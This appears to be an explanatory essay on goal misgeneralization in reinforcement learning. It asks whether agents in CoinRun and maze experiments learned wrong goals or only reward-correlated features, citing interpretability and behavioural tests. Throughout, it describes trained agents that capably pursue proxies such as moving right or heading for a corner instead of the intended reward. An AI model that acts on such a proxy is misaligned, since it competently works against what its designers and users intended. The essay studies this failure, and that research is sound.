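# Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents: wrong goals or learned feature correlations?

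## What happened in these experiments, and what is disputed about them?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent keeps its skills when its surroundings change, but it stops doing what earned the reward. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* and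 showed their agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. They trained one agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it usually went to the gem. A third agent earned reward for opening chests and was trained in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

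The CoinRun behaviour is not in much doubt. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced it with a different training algorithm and network. They label the CoinRun clips on their video page as cherry-picked, and an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so counts over many levels are better evidence than any clip. People disagree about how to describe the behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a write-up of a summer school discussion, gives the usual description, "The agent learned the wrong goal." A more modest description is that the agent learned to respond to things on the screen that coincided with reward in training, and kept responding to them after they no longer did. It is not obvious that the first description predicts anything the second does not.

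### How the agents learn

At each step the agent receives a picture of the game and selects an action. Its policy is the rule that turns pictures into actions. In CoinRun, reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0. The agent is trained to maximize its expected total reward, with a small discount for delay. Langosco and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.999 per step, so a coin 500 steps away counts for about 6 points.

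They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which belongs to a family called policy gradient methods. The agent plays many episodes with its current policy. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better results than usual become more likely. "Than usual" needs a yardstick, and a second output of the network supplies it: the critic, which estimates future reward from the current picture. The policy, by contrast, is often called the actor. The basic update follows the gradient

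$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ on seeing picture $s$, and $A(s,a)$, the advantage, is the amount by which the result beat the critic's estimate. PPO adds a brake. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates, 20 per cent in these experiments. Once training is over, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, so the two outputs can come apart.

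The update formula contains an image of the screen, an action and a number, but no term for the coin. When a jump to the right leads to reward, the update makes that jump more likely given everything on the screen. In training, that included the coin, the wall next to it and the agent's position at the far end of the level.

The policy and the critic share a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, called a channel. These numbers, or activations, are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier ones, so a deep channel may respond to something like a coin or a wall, and its high activations show roughly where that object is in the image. Researchers can read these activations and overwrite them to see how the agent's behaviour changes.

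The network that Langosco and colleagues used has no memory and receives only the current frame, so the agent cannot carry a plan over from one step to the next. If the agent has a goal, that goal must show in how it responds to each frame. Lack of memory does not explain the failure, though, because Shah and colleagues used a network with a memory component, and their agent also ran past the coin.

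The games come from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like environments in which a program randomly generates each level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. With that many levels, an agent cannot succeed by memorizing button presses and has to handle layouts it has never seen. A new level from the same generator is still like the training levels, because the same rules produced it. A situation is out of distribution when it differs systematically from those in training, such as when the coin is no longer at the end. The training levels varied greatly in layout, but the coin was always at the end.

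### What the term means

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as follows. Someone trains an agent to maximize a reward $R$ and then deploys it out of distribution. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now achieves low reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward, $R'$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. Armstrong and colleagues put the idea in symbols, writing $\mathcal{E}$ for the training environments, $\mathcal{E}'$ for the test environments, $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximizes $R$:

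$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

In CoinRun, $R$ rewards the agent for getting the coin and $R'$ rewards it for reaching the right-hand end. In training these are the same event, so no amount of training reward could distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues call an objective like $R'$ a proxy, meaning that it is correlated with the intended objective in training but can diverge from it later.

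Goal misgeneralization differs from capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything useful. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. Shah and colleagues flipped the image upside down for an agent in a 3D environment, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Both groups think the distinction matters for safety because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one headed for the wrong place can use its skills to get into arbitrarily bad states.

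Goal failures can be hard to distinguish from capability failures. One could say that the CoinRun agent lacks a capability, namely going to coins wherever they are. Shah and colleagues try to resolve this by also requiring that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little extra tuning would get the model to do the task. There is some evidence that the CoinRun agent would pass. Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent 100,000 further training steps with a reward estimate that favoured the coin, and it collected more coins and turned back for one that the standard agent left behind. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so this is at best a partial pass.

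The 2021 version of the work by Langosco and colleagues called the problem an "objective robustness failure". They later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, where the reward itself favours the wrong thing. The older vocabulary developed out of concern about mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. Evan Hubinger, who helped develop that idea, defined a capability-robust agent in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) as one that "performs well on its behavioral objective" even off-distribution.

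Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without an internal optimizer and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. Shah and colleagues require only behaviour consistent with a goal, not an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. The abstract of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes policies as behaving "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal". Because the published definitions concern behaviour, pointing out that nobody has found a goal inside the CoinRun network does not refute these papers.

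### The goal account

The goal account holds that the agent acts to bring about some outcome, and that naming the outcome explains and predicts what it does. The best argument for this account is that one simple fact about the agent predicts its behavior in many situations. When the CoinRun agent is put in a new level, with the enemies and platforms rearranged, it presses different buttons but still tends to end up at the end of the level. An observer who knows that it heads there can guess where it will be in half a minute without knowing which way it will jump next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system, as though it had beliefs and desires, the intentional stance, and Shah and colleagues cite it as the inspiration for their definition.

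The goal account also explains why the CoinRun failure looks so different from the failure with the flipped picture. Langosco and colleagues argue that capabilities and goals can be formally separated in reinforcement learning, since capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding what it rewards. The account requires only that the agent's behaviour be organized around an outcome, so that the agent takes a different route when its usual one is blocked. The network doesn't need to contain a planner.

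### The feature account

The feature account holds that the agent's actions are learned responses to features that correlated with reward in training. A feature can be any property of the picture or situation that a network can detect, such as colour, position or distance. The account does not claim that the agent memorizes button presses. A convolutional network can respond to a gap ahead, an approaching enemy, the distance to a wall, or combinations of these, and these responses carry over to levels it has never seen. Skilful behaviour in a new level is therefore consistent with the feature account.

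The feature-correlation account has the advantage of starting from what training is known to do. The policy gradient strengthens responses to whatever was on the screen when things went well. The account also leads us to expect untidy results, such as an agent that goes for the coin when the coin is close and otherwise moves right, or a critic that is sensitive to one feature while the policy follows another. Explaining such cases in terms of goals requires adding further goals or exceptions. People who describe agents as having goals also tend to use other mental words. Armstrong and colleagues describe their standard agent as "too afraid" to go near some monsters, and ask readers in a footnote to pardon the anthropomorphization.

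Much of the argument for this account comes from Langosco and colleagues themselves. They compare goal misgeneralization to a familiar problem in supervised learning, where a network trained on labelled examples comes to rely on unreliable features, or shortcuts. Shah and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies using pictures where every wolf appeared with snow. It then predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow. This closely resembles the case of the coin and the end wall, because in both cases many different rules fit the training data equally well. Which rule the system learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to rely on features that are simpler for the network, or to occur more often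 than the true reward.

They also say that reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning, where it is hard to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal. Shah and colleagues are less cautious and offer a reading on which the wolf classifier has the "misgeneralized goal" of detecting snow. A defender of the feature account can fairly reply that the word "goal" is no longer useful if it applies to a program that only labels pictures. But that reply does not automatically apply to an agent that takes hundreds of steps and navigates around obstacles.

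### What each account must say in advance

The wrong-goal and feature-correlation accounts can both be true of the same agent. A network that reached the end wall from any starting point would do so by responding to features, since it has nothing else to respond to. It is more useful to compare what the accounts predict, but both are weak here because either can be made to fit any result afterwards.

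The goal account can be made to fit any behaviour, because for any policy one can write a reward function that gives a point for each action the policy takes and nothing for any other. By that standard every agent pursues its behavioural objective perfectly, and no failure counts as a capability failure. Nobody seriously proposes such a reward function, but milder versions of the move are easy to make. For example, if the CoinRun agent picks up a nearby coin, one can say its goal was "coins or the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, might also explain what they saw, and say that for their purposes it is enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. Shah and colleagues concede that their framework "does not predict in advance" whether training will yield the intended goal or the misgeneralized one.

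The goal account therefore predicts behaviour only if its proponents specify the outcome in advance, precisely enough to distinguish it from similar outcomes, and state the situations in which the description should apply. They must also predict what the agent will do when reaching the outcome requires it to depart from its usual actions. For example, an agent that has overshot its target should turn around. Finally, they must decide in advance what would count as a loss of skill, because otherwise they could explain an agent getting stuck in a corner by claiming that the corner was its goal.

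The feature account has a similar problem, because a network's output is always some function of its input and some feature will always fit it. Its proponents have to identify the features, in the picture or in the activations, and specify how strongly each one influences the agent's choices and what happens when two of them favour different choices. Calling a feature "salient" is not enough if the only evidence of salience is that the agent followed it. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues favoured colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to influence their maze agents' choices more strongly than colour. Both results are compatible with the claim that salient features win. Brown and Young also found that their agents' choices between pairs of unfamiliar objects mostly fit a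 single ranking, as one would expect if the agents had something like preferences, so their results do not settle the argument in favour of the feature account either.

In an ordinary CoinRun level, the agent starts on the left and the end is on the right, so "it heads for the end of the level" and "it moves right" describe the same run. Their predictions differ only if someone alters the level so that moving right no longer leads to the end, or leads beyond it.

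## Was the CoinRun agent heading for a place or only moving right?

In the original version of CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, obstacles kill on contact, and a level ends when the character dies, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps. During training, the coin was next to the wall at the end of the level, so the reward was equally consistent with "get the coin", "get to the wall" and "go far to the right".

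In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the study by Langosco and colleagues, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) put the coin at random spots that the agent could reach. They counted a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin but got to the end of the level.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent can bump into the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would get a coin that is in the level but doesn't appear in the picture. A trained agent that ignores coins should reach the end without the coin about as often as an agent that can't see it. The trained agent did so somewhat less often.

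Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder baseline, a script that takes no input from the game. At each step it picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. This script got the coin in 55.50% of levels, while their trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. They note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues reported and that the two groups used different baselines, so the figures shouldn't be compared directly. But the script's score alone shows that a policy can get the coin in more than half of the levels without detecting it.

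The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too big to be luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points if the script ran on as many levels as the agent. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent survives longer, avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less often. A runner that dies halfway through a level can't bump into a coin in the second half. That is a reasonable guess, but comparing the agent with a blind script can't confirm it, because the two differ both in what they see and in how well they play. Hiding the coin from a trained agent is a better control, since its skill at dodging stays the same.

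A gap remained with the better control, so the agent may respond weakly to coins. The feature account explains this more easily. The coin was on the screen every time the agent earned its reward, so it would be a bit odd if training had left the policy with no response to it. Someone who thinks the agent's goal is the end of the level has to treat the gap as noise or add a second, weaker goal.

Shah and colleagues describe their CoinRun agent as having "a misgeneralized goal of reaching the end of the level", but tests that move the coin can't establish that, because the end of the level is always on the right. An agent that heads for the end and an agent that only moves right will get identical scores.

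### A direction or a destination

An agent has a directional bias if it tends to choose an action such as "right" wherever it is. It has a navigational target if it approaches a place or object from different starting points and around obstacles. Animal behaviour researchers have distinguished the two for decades, and their methods transfer quite well to reinforcement learning agents.

The review *Place vs. Response Learning* describes two tasks that the psychologist Edward Tolman gave rats in a plus-shaped maze in the 1940s. In one, the food stayed in the same arm whichever end the rat started from, so the rat had to learn a place. In the other, the food switched arms along with the starting point so that a right turn always led to it, and the rat had to learn a turn. A variant is closer to CoinRun. The experimenter always releases the animal from the same arm and always puts the food in,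 say, the right-hand arm, so both "go to that arm" and "turn right" always lead to it. To find out which one the animal has learned, the experimenter releases it from the arm opposite the original start and leaves the landmarks around the maze where they were. An animal that learned the place makes the opposite turn, as *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol* explains, while an animal that learned the turn repeats it and ends up in the wrong arm.

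Bird migration supplies a version on a larger scale. Between 1948 and 1957 the ornithologist A. Perdeck caught 11,247 starlings in the Netherlands during their migration and had them flown to Switzerland. According to Chernetsov and Utvenko (2025), in *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going*, the adult birds corrected for this and flew northwest, towards their usual winter quarters in northwestern France and southern England. The young birds kept going southwest and spent the winter in southern France and Spain. Until Perdeck moved them, both groups would have looked like birds that knew where they were going. The young ones had a compass direction that happened to lead to the right place from the Netherlands. (The matter is less tidy today. Chernetsov and Utvenko think first-time migrants of many species have some ability to control their location, so a creature can have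 a bit of both.)

For CoinRun the corresponding tests would look something like this.

| Change to the level | An agent that only moves right | An agent that is heading for the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pass the end wall (overshooting) | Carries on to the right | Stops, or stays near the wall |
| The route to the end first leads left (detour) | Gets stuck against the obstacle | Goes left, then right |
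| The agent starts beyond the end of the level (return after displacement) | Moves further away | Turns back |

Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. This amounts to a test of whether the agent will return to the coin, and the agent failed. The game's controls did not prevent it from returning, because their retrained agent turned back in the same level. The example does not test whether the agent would return to the end of the level, because it was already there. Ordinary CoinRun levels are a poor place to look for detours. A script that never goes left still collects more than half the coins, which suggests that many levels don't really require a detour.

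The agent's limited view also restricts how much a target could matter. The agent sees only a window of the level, centred on the character and moving with it, and its network has no memory. When the end wall is out of view, the network has no information about how far away the wall is, or even whether it exists. It can rely only on the fact that the end was always to the right in training. Until the wall is on the screen, "head for the end" and "go right" are therefore the same policy, and no experiment on the agent's behaviour could separate them.

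### An end wall that lets the agent through

Langosco and colleagues tested for overshooting by changing the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through. The true rate could be a little lower, around 97%, but the agent is very unlikely to stop often.

This is evidence against the agent heading for the wall. If its goal had been to reach the wall and stay there, we would expect it to slow down, hover, or come back in at least some runs. It seems instead to have been responding to a clear path, moving right for as long as nothing blocked the way.

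However, the test is less decisive than it looks, because collecting the coin ends a training episode. The agent therefore got almost no training in what to do after arriving, so overshooting the wall is much less surprising in a CoinRun agent than overshooting a nest would be in an animal. The formal definition of the proxy also leaves out what happens after arrival. Armstrong and colleagues define the reward function that their agent appears to follow as 1 when the agent first gets to the right of the level. Nothing an agent did after arriving would affect this reward, so an agent that maximized it exactly could still walk through the wall.

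Indifference doesn't predict 114 out of 114 either, because an agent with nothing left to gain might wander, and this one didn't. A defender of the goal account can say instead that the goal was to get as far right as possible. That fits every result so far, but the revision came after the result, and it makes the same predictions as a directional bias on every test reported for CoinRun. Since the permeable-wall test, the agent's reaching the end of the level is evidence only that it moves right and is good at not dying, not that the end was its destination.

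The agent's skill also needs explaining, and researchers can examine the network's internals to check whether that skill can be a set of responses to features.

### What Hilton and colleagues found inside a CoinRun network

Hilton and colleagues (2020) did this before anyone had tested an agent with moved coins. They trained a convolutional network without memory on the original version of CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They then used attribution, which assigns each activation a share of the credit for an output, to find which activations influenced the critic's estimate. An activation that raises the estimate has positive attribution, which Hilton and colleagues describe as "good news". Because a layer has dozens of channels, they used dimensionality reduction to summarize them as a few directions in activation space, and labelled each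 direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly.

"Understanding RL Vision" found directions in the third of the network's five convolutional layers that responded to recognizable things, including coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, platform edges and long left-facing walls. So the network had a kind of coin detector, though the detector also responded to a marker in the corner of the screen that showed the character running right at full speed. Coins never appeared in the left half of the training images, because the character is always in the centre and the coin is always ahead. A network trained this way has therefore never seen a coin that the agent has already passed. On the feature account, it's not surprising that the agent leaves such a coin behind.

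For a single time step, the critic's estimate of success mistakenly jumped from 95% to 98%. Hilton and colleagues traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. The network apparently processed the shape as a coin.

They then edited the weights to make the agent blind to a chosen feature. If $v$ is the direction in activation space that corresponds to the feature, the matrix

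$$P = I - \frac{1}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v v^{\top}$$

removes the component along $v$ from any activation vector and leaves the rest as it was. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next layer by $P$, so that later layers no longer received any information along that direction. They tested each edited agent on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Levels failed by hitting a buzzsaw | Levels failed by hitting an enemy moving left | Levels failed by hitting an enemy moving right |
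|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Editing the network mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. The rise in the last column may be because enemies can turn round. The edited agent was only partly blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the agent died on them in 32.20% of levels, more often than the edited agent did, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

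I think the edits matter to the dispute about goals mainly because they show that some of the agent's abilities can be removed separately. Without its response to buzzsaws, the agent still runs, jumps and avoids enemies. We would expect this from a collection of learned responses, but it is also compatible with an agent that has a goal and no longer detects one hazard on the way to it, so the edits don't decide the matter. Hilton and colleagues did not edit the coin direction or the long-wall direction. Blinding the network to long walls would have directly tested whether the policy uses them.

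Attribution can mislead in CoinRun because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result in training. If the coin is then moved to the middle of the level, the first network's estimate rises by 1 point when the coin appears, and the second's rises by 3. Nothing in the training data would favour one network over the other.

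### The critic and the wall

In 2021 Koch, Langosco and colleagues took up these tools because they had noticed that Hilton's critic seemed to give the coin credit, yet agents ran past coins. They first tested Hilton's published network on levels with moved coins. Like their own, it ran rightwards to the end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin. When they repeated the attribution on those levels, the coin mostly no longer received positive credit, and the single clean coin direction was gone. They instead found several directions whose image patches contained coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and they called this part of their results somewhat inconclusive. A plot of the critic's estimate over one run was clearer, with perhaps a small rise at the coin and a far larger one when the right-hand wall came into view.

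Jacob Hilton replied that he had trained his network on the older version of CoinRun, which paints the character's speed into a corner of the picture. The levels with moved coins came from the newer version, which doesn't, so the network was further from its training conditions than the experimenters had realized, for a reason unrelated to coins. They had also used the new levels both to choose the important directions and to measure the credit. He suggested choosing the directions on the original levels and measuring on the new ones, because the coin direction might still receive some credit on the new levels, but too little to be picked out as important. He added that less credit could mean either that the early layers respond less to a misplaced coin or that the later layers make less use of the response. He also cautioned that the image patches used to illustrate a direction are its most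 extreme examples, so a direction that gives coins only a small weight may still show coins in most of its patches.

Even so, Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as "trying to get to the end of the level", though he wrote this before the permeable-wall experiment.

Langosco and colleagues added two kinds of evidence in the later paper. They compared the critic's estimates with and without a coin (n = 950), and they made attribution maps by a simpler method, calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter the critic's output. The maps put large weight on the end wall in both training and test levels, and occasional weight on the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers looked only at the size of the attribution because its sign was hard to interpret. They say the maps alone suggest that the wall is more important than the coin, though the coin might still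 matter somewhat. They inferred that the critic had learned a proxy tied to the wall and that the actor had learned to move right.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined the policy rather than the critic in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, then ran it on 1,000 levels with moved coins. A second, better-informed agent took over whenever the first became uncertain which action to take. One measure of uncertainty is how low the probability of the most likely action is. The misplaced coin rarely made the agent uncertain, even though it was what differed from training. The agent was most often uncertain when it reached the far right wall.

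Trinh and colleagues suggest one interpretation, that the agent "realizes there is no coin to be found". I don't think the evidence supports that. In training, the agent rarely stayed at the wall for long, because reaching the coin there ended the level. A policy with almost no training in a situation can easily give vague outputs, whether or not it represents the coin as missing.

Trinh and colleagues also trained two more decision rules that could choose at every step between the original agent and the expert. One received the raw picture, and it chose the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations in the second-to-last layer of the original agent's policy. It chose the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay in its training data. Trinh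 and colleagues conclude that the policy's representation does not capture the coin at all. That may be right for the layer they used, but the result is evidence of what a second learner managed to extract from that layer, and Hilton's coin detector was much earlier in the network. A network can detect a coin in its middle layers and discard the information before it chooses an action.

### Why the actor and the critic differ

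It seems strange that one network should respond to the wall when it estimates reward and disregard the wall when it acts. But the two parts have different jobs. The critic's training minimizes the squared gap between its estimate $\hat V(o)$ for a picture $o$ and the return $\hat V_{\text{target}}$ calculated from what happened next:

$$\ell_V = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{o \in B}\left(\hat V(o) - \hat V_{\text{target}}(o)\right)^2$$

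where $B$ is a batch of pictures. In CoinRun the return depends on how likely the agent is to survive and how long it will take. After discounting, an agent that is certain to succeed should have a value of about 7.4 when the coin is 300 steps away and about 9.8 when it is 20 steps away. The sight of the end wall is excellent news for this estimate, since it shows that the level is nearly over and few hazards remain.

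That information doesn't help the actor choose actions. On open ground, the best action is to go right whether the coin is 300 steps away or 20. The best action does change when there is a gap or an enemy just ahead, so training pushes the actor to respond to hazards and hardly at all to the wall. The two proxies come from the same levels and the same reward, but they differ because the actor was trained to choose actions and the critic to predict reward. This is an explanation after the fact, and nobody has tested it on this agent, but it fits what is known about actor-critic systems more generally.

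*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the actor and the critic "may prefer different features". *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that estimating value accurately requires details of the particular level that the best policy doesn't need. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train agents on Procgen games, with separate networks for the actor and the critic. They estimated how much information each network's activations carried, compared with a shared network. Information about which training level the agent was in fell by 20% in the actor and rose by 35% in the critic. Information linking one moment to the next fell by 96% in the actor and rose by 324% in the critic. Information about the expected return rose by 37%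 in the actor and 41% in the critic, so the actor still carried information about value.

They illustrate the extreme case with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept or reject each one. The most compact representation that still allows perfect choices has just two states, "accept" and "reject", and keeps no record of which parts come next. A CoinRun actor with a similarly compact representation would need a few states, such as "run", "jump now" and "wait", and none of them would have to represent the coin or the wall.

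Langosco and colleagues' agent had a shared network, so the figures from Garcin and colleagues don't carry over directly. Those figures show what the actor and critic each tend to encode when they are free to specialize. In a shared network, the actor receives activations that include the information the critic needs, but it can still give that information no weight.

This makes the phrase "the agent's goal" ambiguous. If the goal is whatever explains the agent's actions, it depends on the actor, and the permeable wall suggests that it is a direction. If the goal is whatever the system rates highly, it depends on the critic, and it is the wall. People who talk about goals usually expect the two to agree, since someone who values a place will normally try to stay there, but the agent goes through the wall although its critic responds strongly to the sight of it. One can define the goal by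 the actor alone, as the behavioural definitions in effect do. But then one can no longer infer what the agent will do from what it values, and that inference is a good part of why anyone would want the word. The feature account avoids this difficulty by treating the network as two functions that training fitted to two different targets.

The critic can still affect behaviour through training, however. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic biases the actor's updates in ways that help the critic's own learning. If the CoinRun agent continued training in levels with a permeable wall, steps beyond the wall might well score worse than the critic predicted, and the actor could start to turn back. Whether the agent is heading for the wall may therefore depend on whether it is still learning.

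### The same label for CoinRun and the maze

The 2021 text describes the CoinRun agent in two ways without choosing between them. In the account of the experiment, the agent has learned to reach the far right end of the level. In the classification of failures, it has substituted "move right" for the true reward. Koch and colleagues call this an "action space proxy", meaning a stand-in for the reward that is simple in terms of which buttons to press. They classify the maze experiment with the cheese the same way.

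The later paper by Langosco and colleagues still treats CoinRun as a case of direction but now treats the maze as a case of location. The change makes sense. Pressing right will get a CoinRun agent through much of a level, but a maze agent that only pressed up and right would get stuck at the first dead end. To reach the corner, it often has to go left or down first, so an ordinary maze, unlike CoinRun, tests whether the agent will take a detour.

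## Can the maze agent's choice between cheese and corner be predicted?

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks in the same way, varying only where the cheese could appear. For network $n$, from 1 to 15, the cheese lay on a random free square among the top-right $n \times n$ squares of each maze. The $n=1$ network is the agent that only ever saw cheese in the corner. Mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the agent always started at the bottom left. Each frame showed the whole maze, so the agent could always see its possible destinations, unlike the CoinRun agent.

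Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the $n=5$ network because it misgeneralizes only some of the time. When the cheese was outside the usual region, the network went to it in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. The $n=1$ and $n=2$ networks never went after cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, so there was no choice to explain. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in a blog post with the same title, add that the $n=5$ network was the first and only one they had looked at.

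The $n=5$ network doesn't quite fit the standard definition of goal misgeneralization. In training, reaching the corner and reaching the cheese earn the same reward for $n=1$ but not for $n=5$, where an agent that walks to the corner and stops there will often miss the cheese. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, makes this point in the comments under the blog post. He concludes that the network learned several goals, each more active in some situations than in others, and that these goals don't all maximize the training reward. His conclusion assumes that what the network learned were goals.

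The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares, and at every fork only one exit leads to the corner. An agent that always pushed up and to the right wouldn't get there. The maze agent has no memory, so it can't try the branches in turn and remember which ones failed. It has to use the image to choose the right exit at every step, and it does this well enough to find the cheese in nearly every training maze. This is much better evidence that the agent has a navigational target than anything in CoinRun.

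The choice isn't entirely clear-cut, though, because in some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one, it settles towards the bottom right. Turner and colleagues admit that they first dismissed these cases as exceptions because they expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. They later decided that the agent's goals were richer than those two.

### Distances that predict the choice

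To find out what influences the choice, Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They excluded mazes without a decision square, the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split, because the agent doesn't have to choose in those mazes. They also excluded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, because these are too similar to the training mazes. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, even though it is a standard example of an agent that ignores cheese.

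They then listed 11 measurements that might predict the outcome. Ten of these are distances between five pairs of places, each measured both in a straight line, ignoring walls, and in steps through the maze. The table shows how accurately each distance alone predicts the outcome. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time.

| Distance between | Straight-line | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% | 73.5% |
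| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The eleventh measurement, the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the game grid, scored 71.3%. So the distances from the cheese all help predict the agent's choice, unlike the distances from the decision square to the corner.

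To combine measurements, the researchers used logistic regression, which gives each one a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Their version penalizes large weights, so that useless measurements end up with weights near zero. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits. Three distances were enough to get 82.4% of the held-out mazes right:

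$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.355 - 1.405\,d_{\text{cheese, corner}} - 0.577\,s_{\text{fork, cheese}} - 0.516\,d_{\text{fork, cheese}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, $d$ is a straight-line distance, $s$ is a number of steps, "corner" is the top-right square and "fork" is the decision square. The distances can't be in squares, because the agent would then almost never reach cheese ten squares from the corner. If they are in standard deviations from the average, as is common, the agent has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in an average maze. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner lowers that to 49%, while one standard deviation of extra steps lowers it only to 69%. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the weights and trust their signs more.

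The regression reduces the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. The agent samples its moves from the policy's output probabilities, so the same maze can end differently on a second run, and some of the remaining errors are unavoidable. With only one run per maze, it is impossible to tell how much of the 17.6% is due to chance.

### Does it matter how close the cheese looks?

The most interesting of the three is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. An agent that wanted the cheese and discounted delay would care only about the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, even that should hardly matter, since cheese 40 steps away is worth 97% as much as cheese 10 steps away. A wall between the agent and the cheese adds steps without changing how close the cheese looks in the picture. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance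 still predicted the choice after they controlled for path distance, and they describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated". Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, so the group predicted it in advance.

But the evidence for the effect is weak. Removing straight-line distance from the regression lowers its accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, or about 37 mazes out of 5,239. Removing path distance lowers it by only 0.5 points, because either distance can substitute for the other. The two have a correlation of 0.886, since cheese that is close in a straight line is usually close by path as well. Removing the distance between cheese and corner lowers accuracy by 6.5 points.

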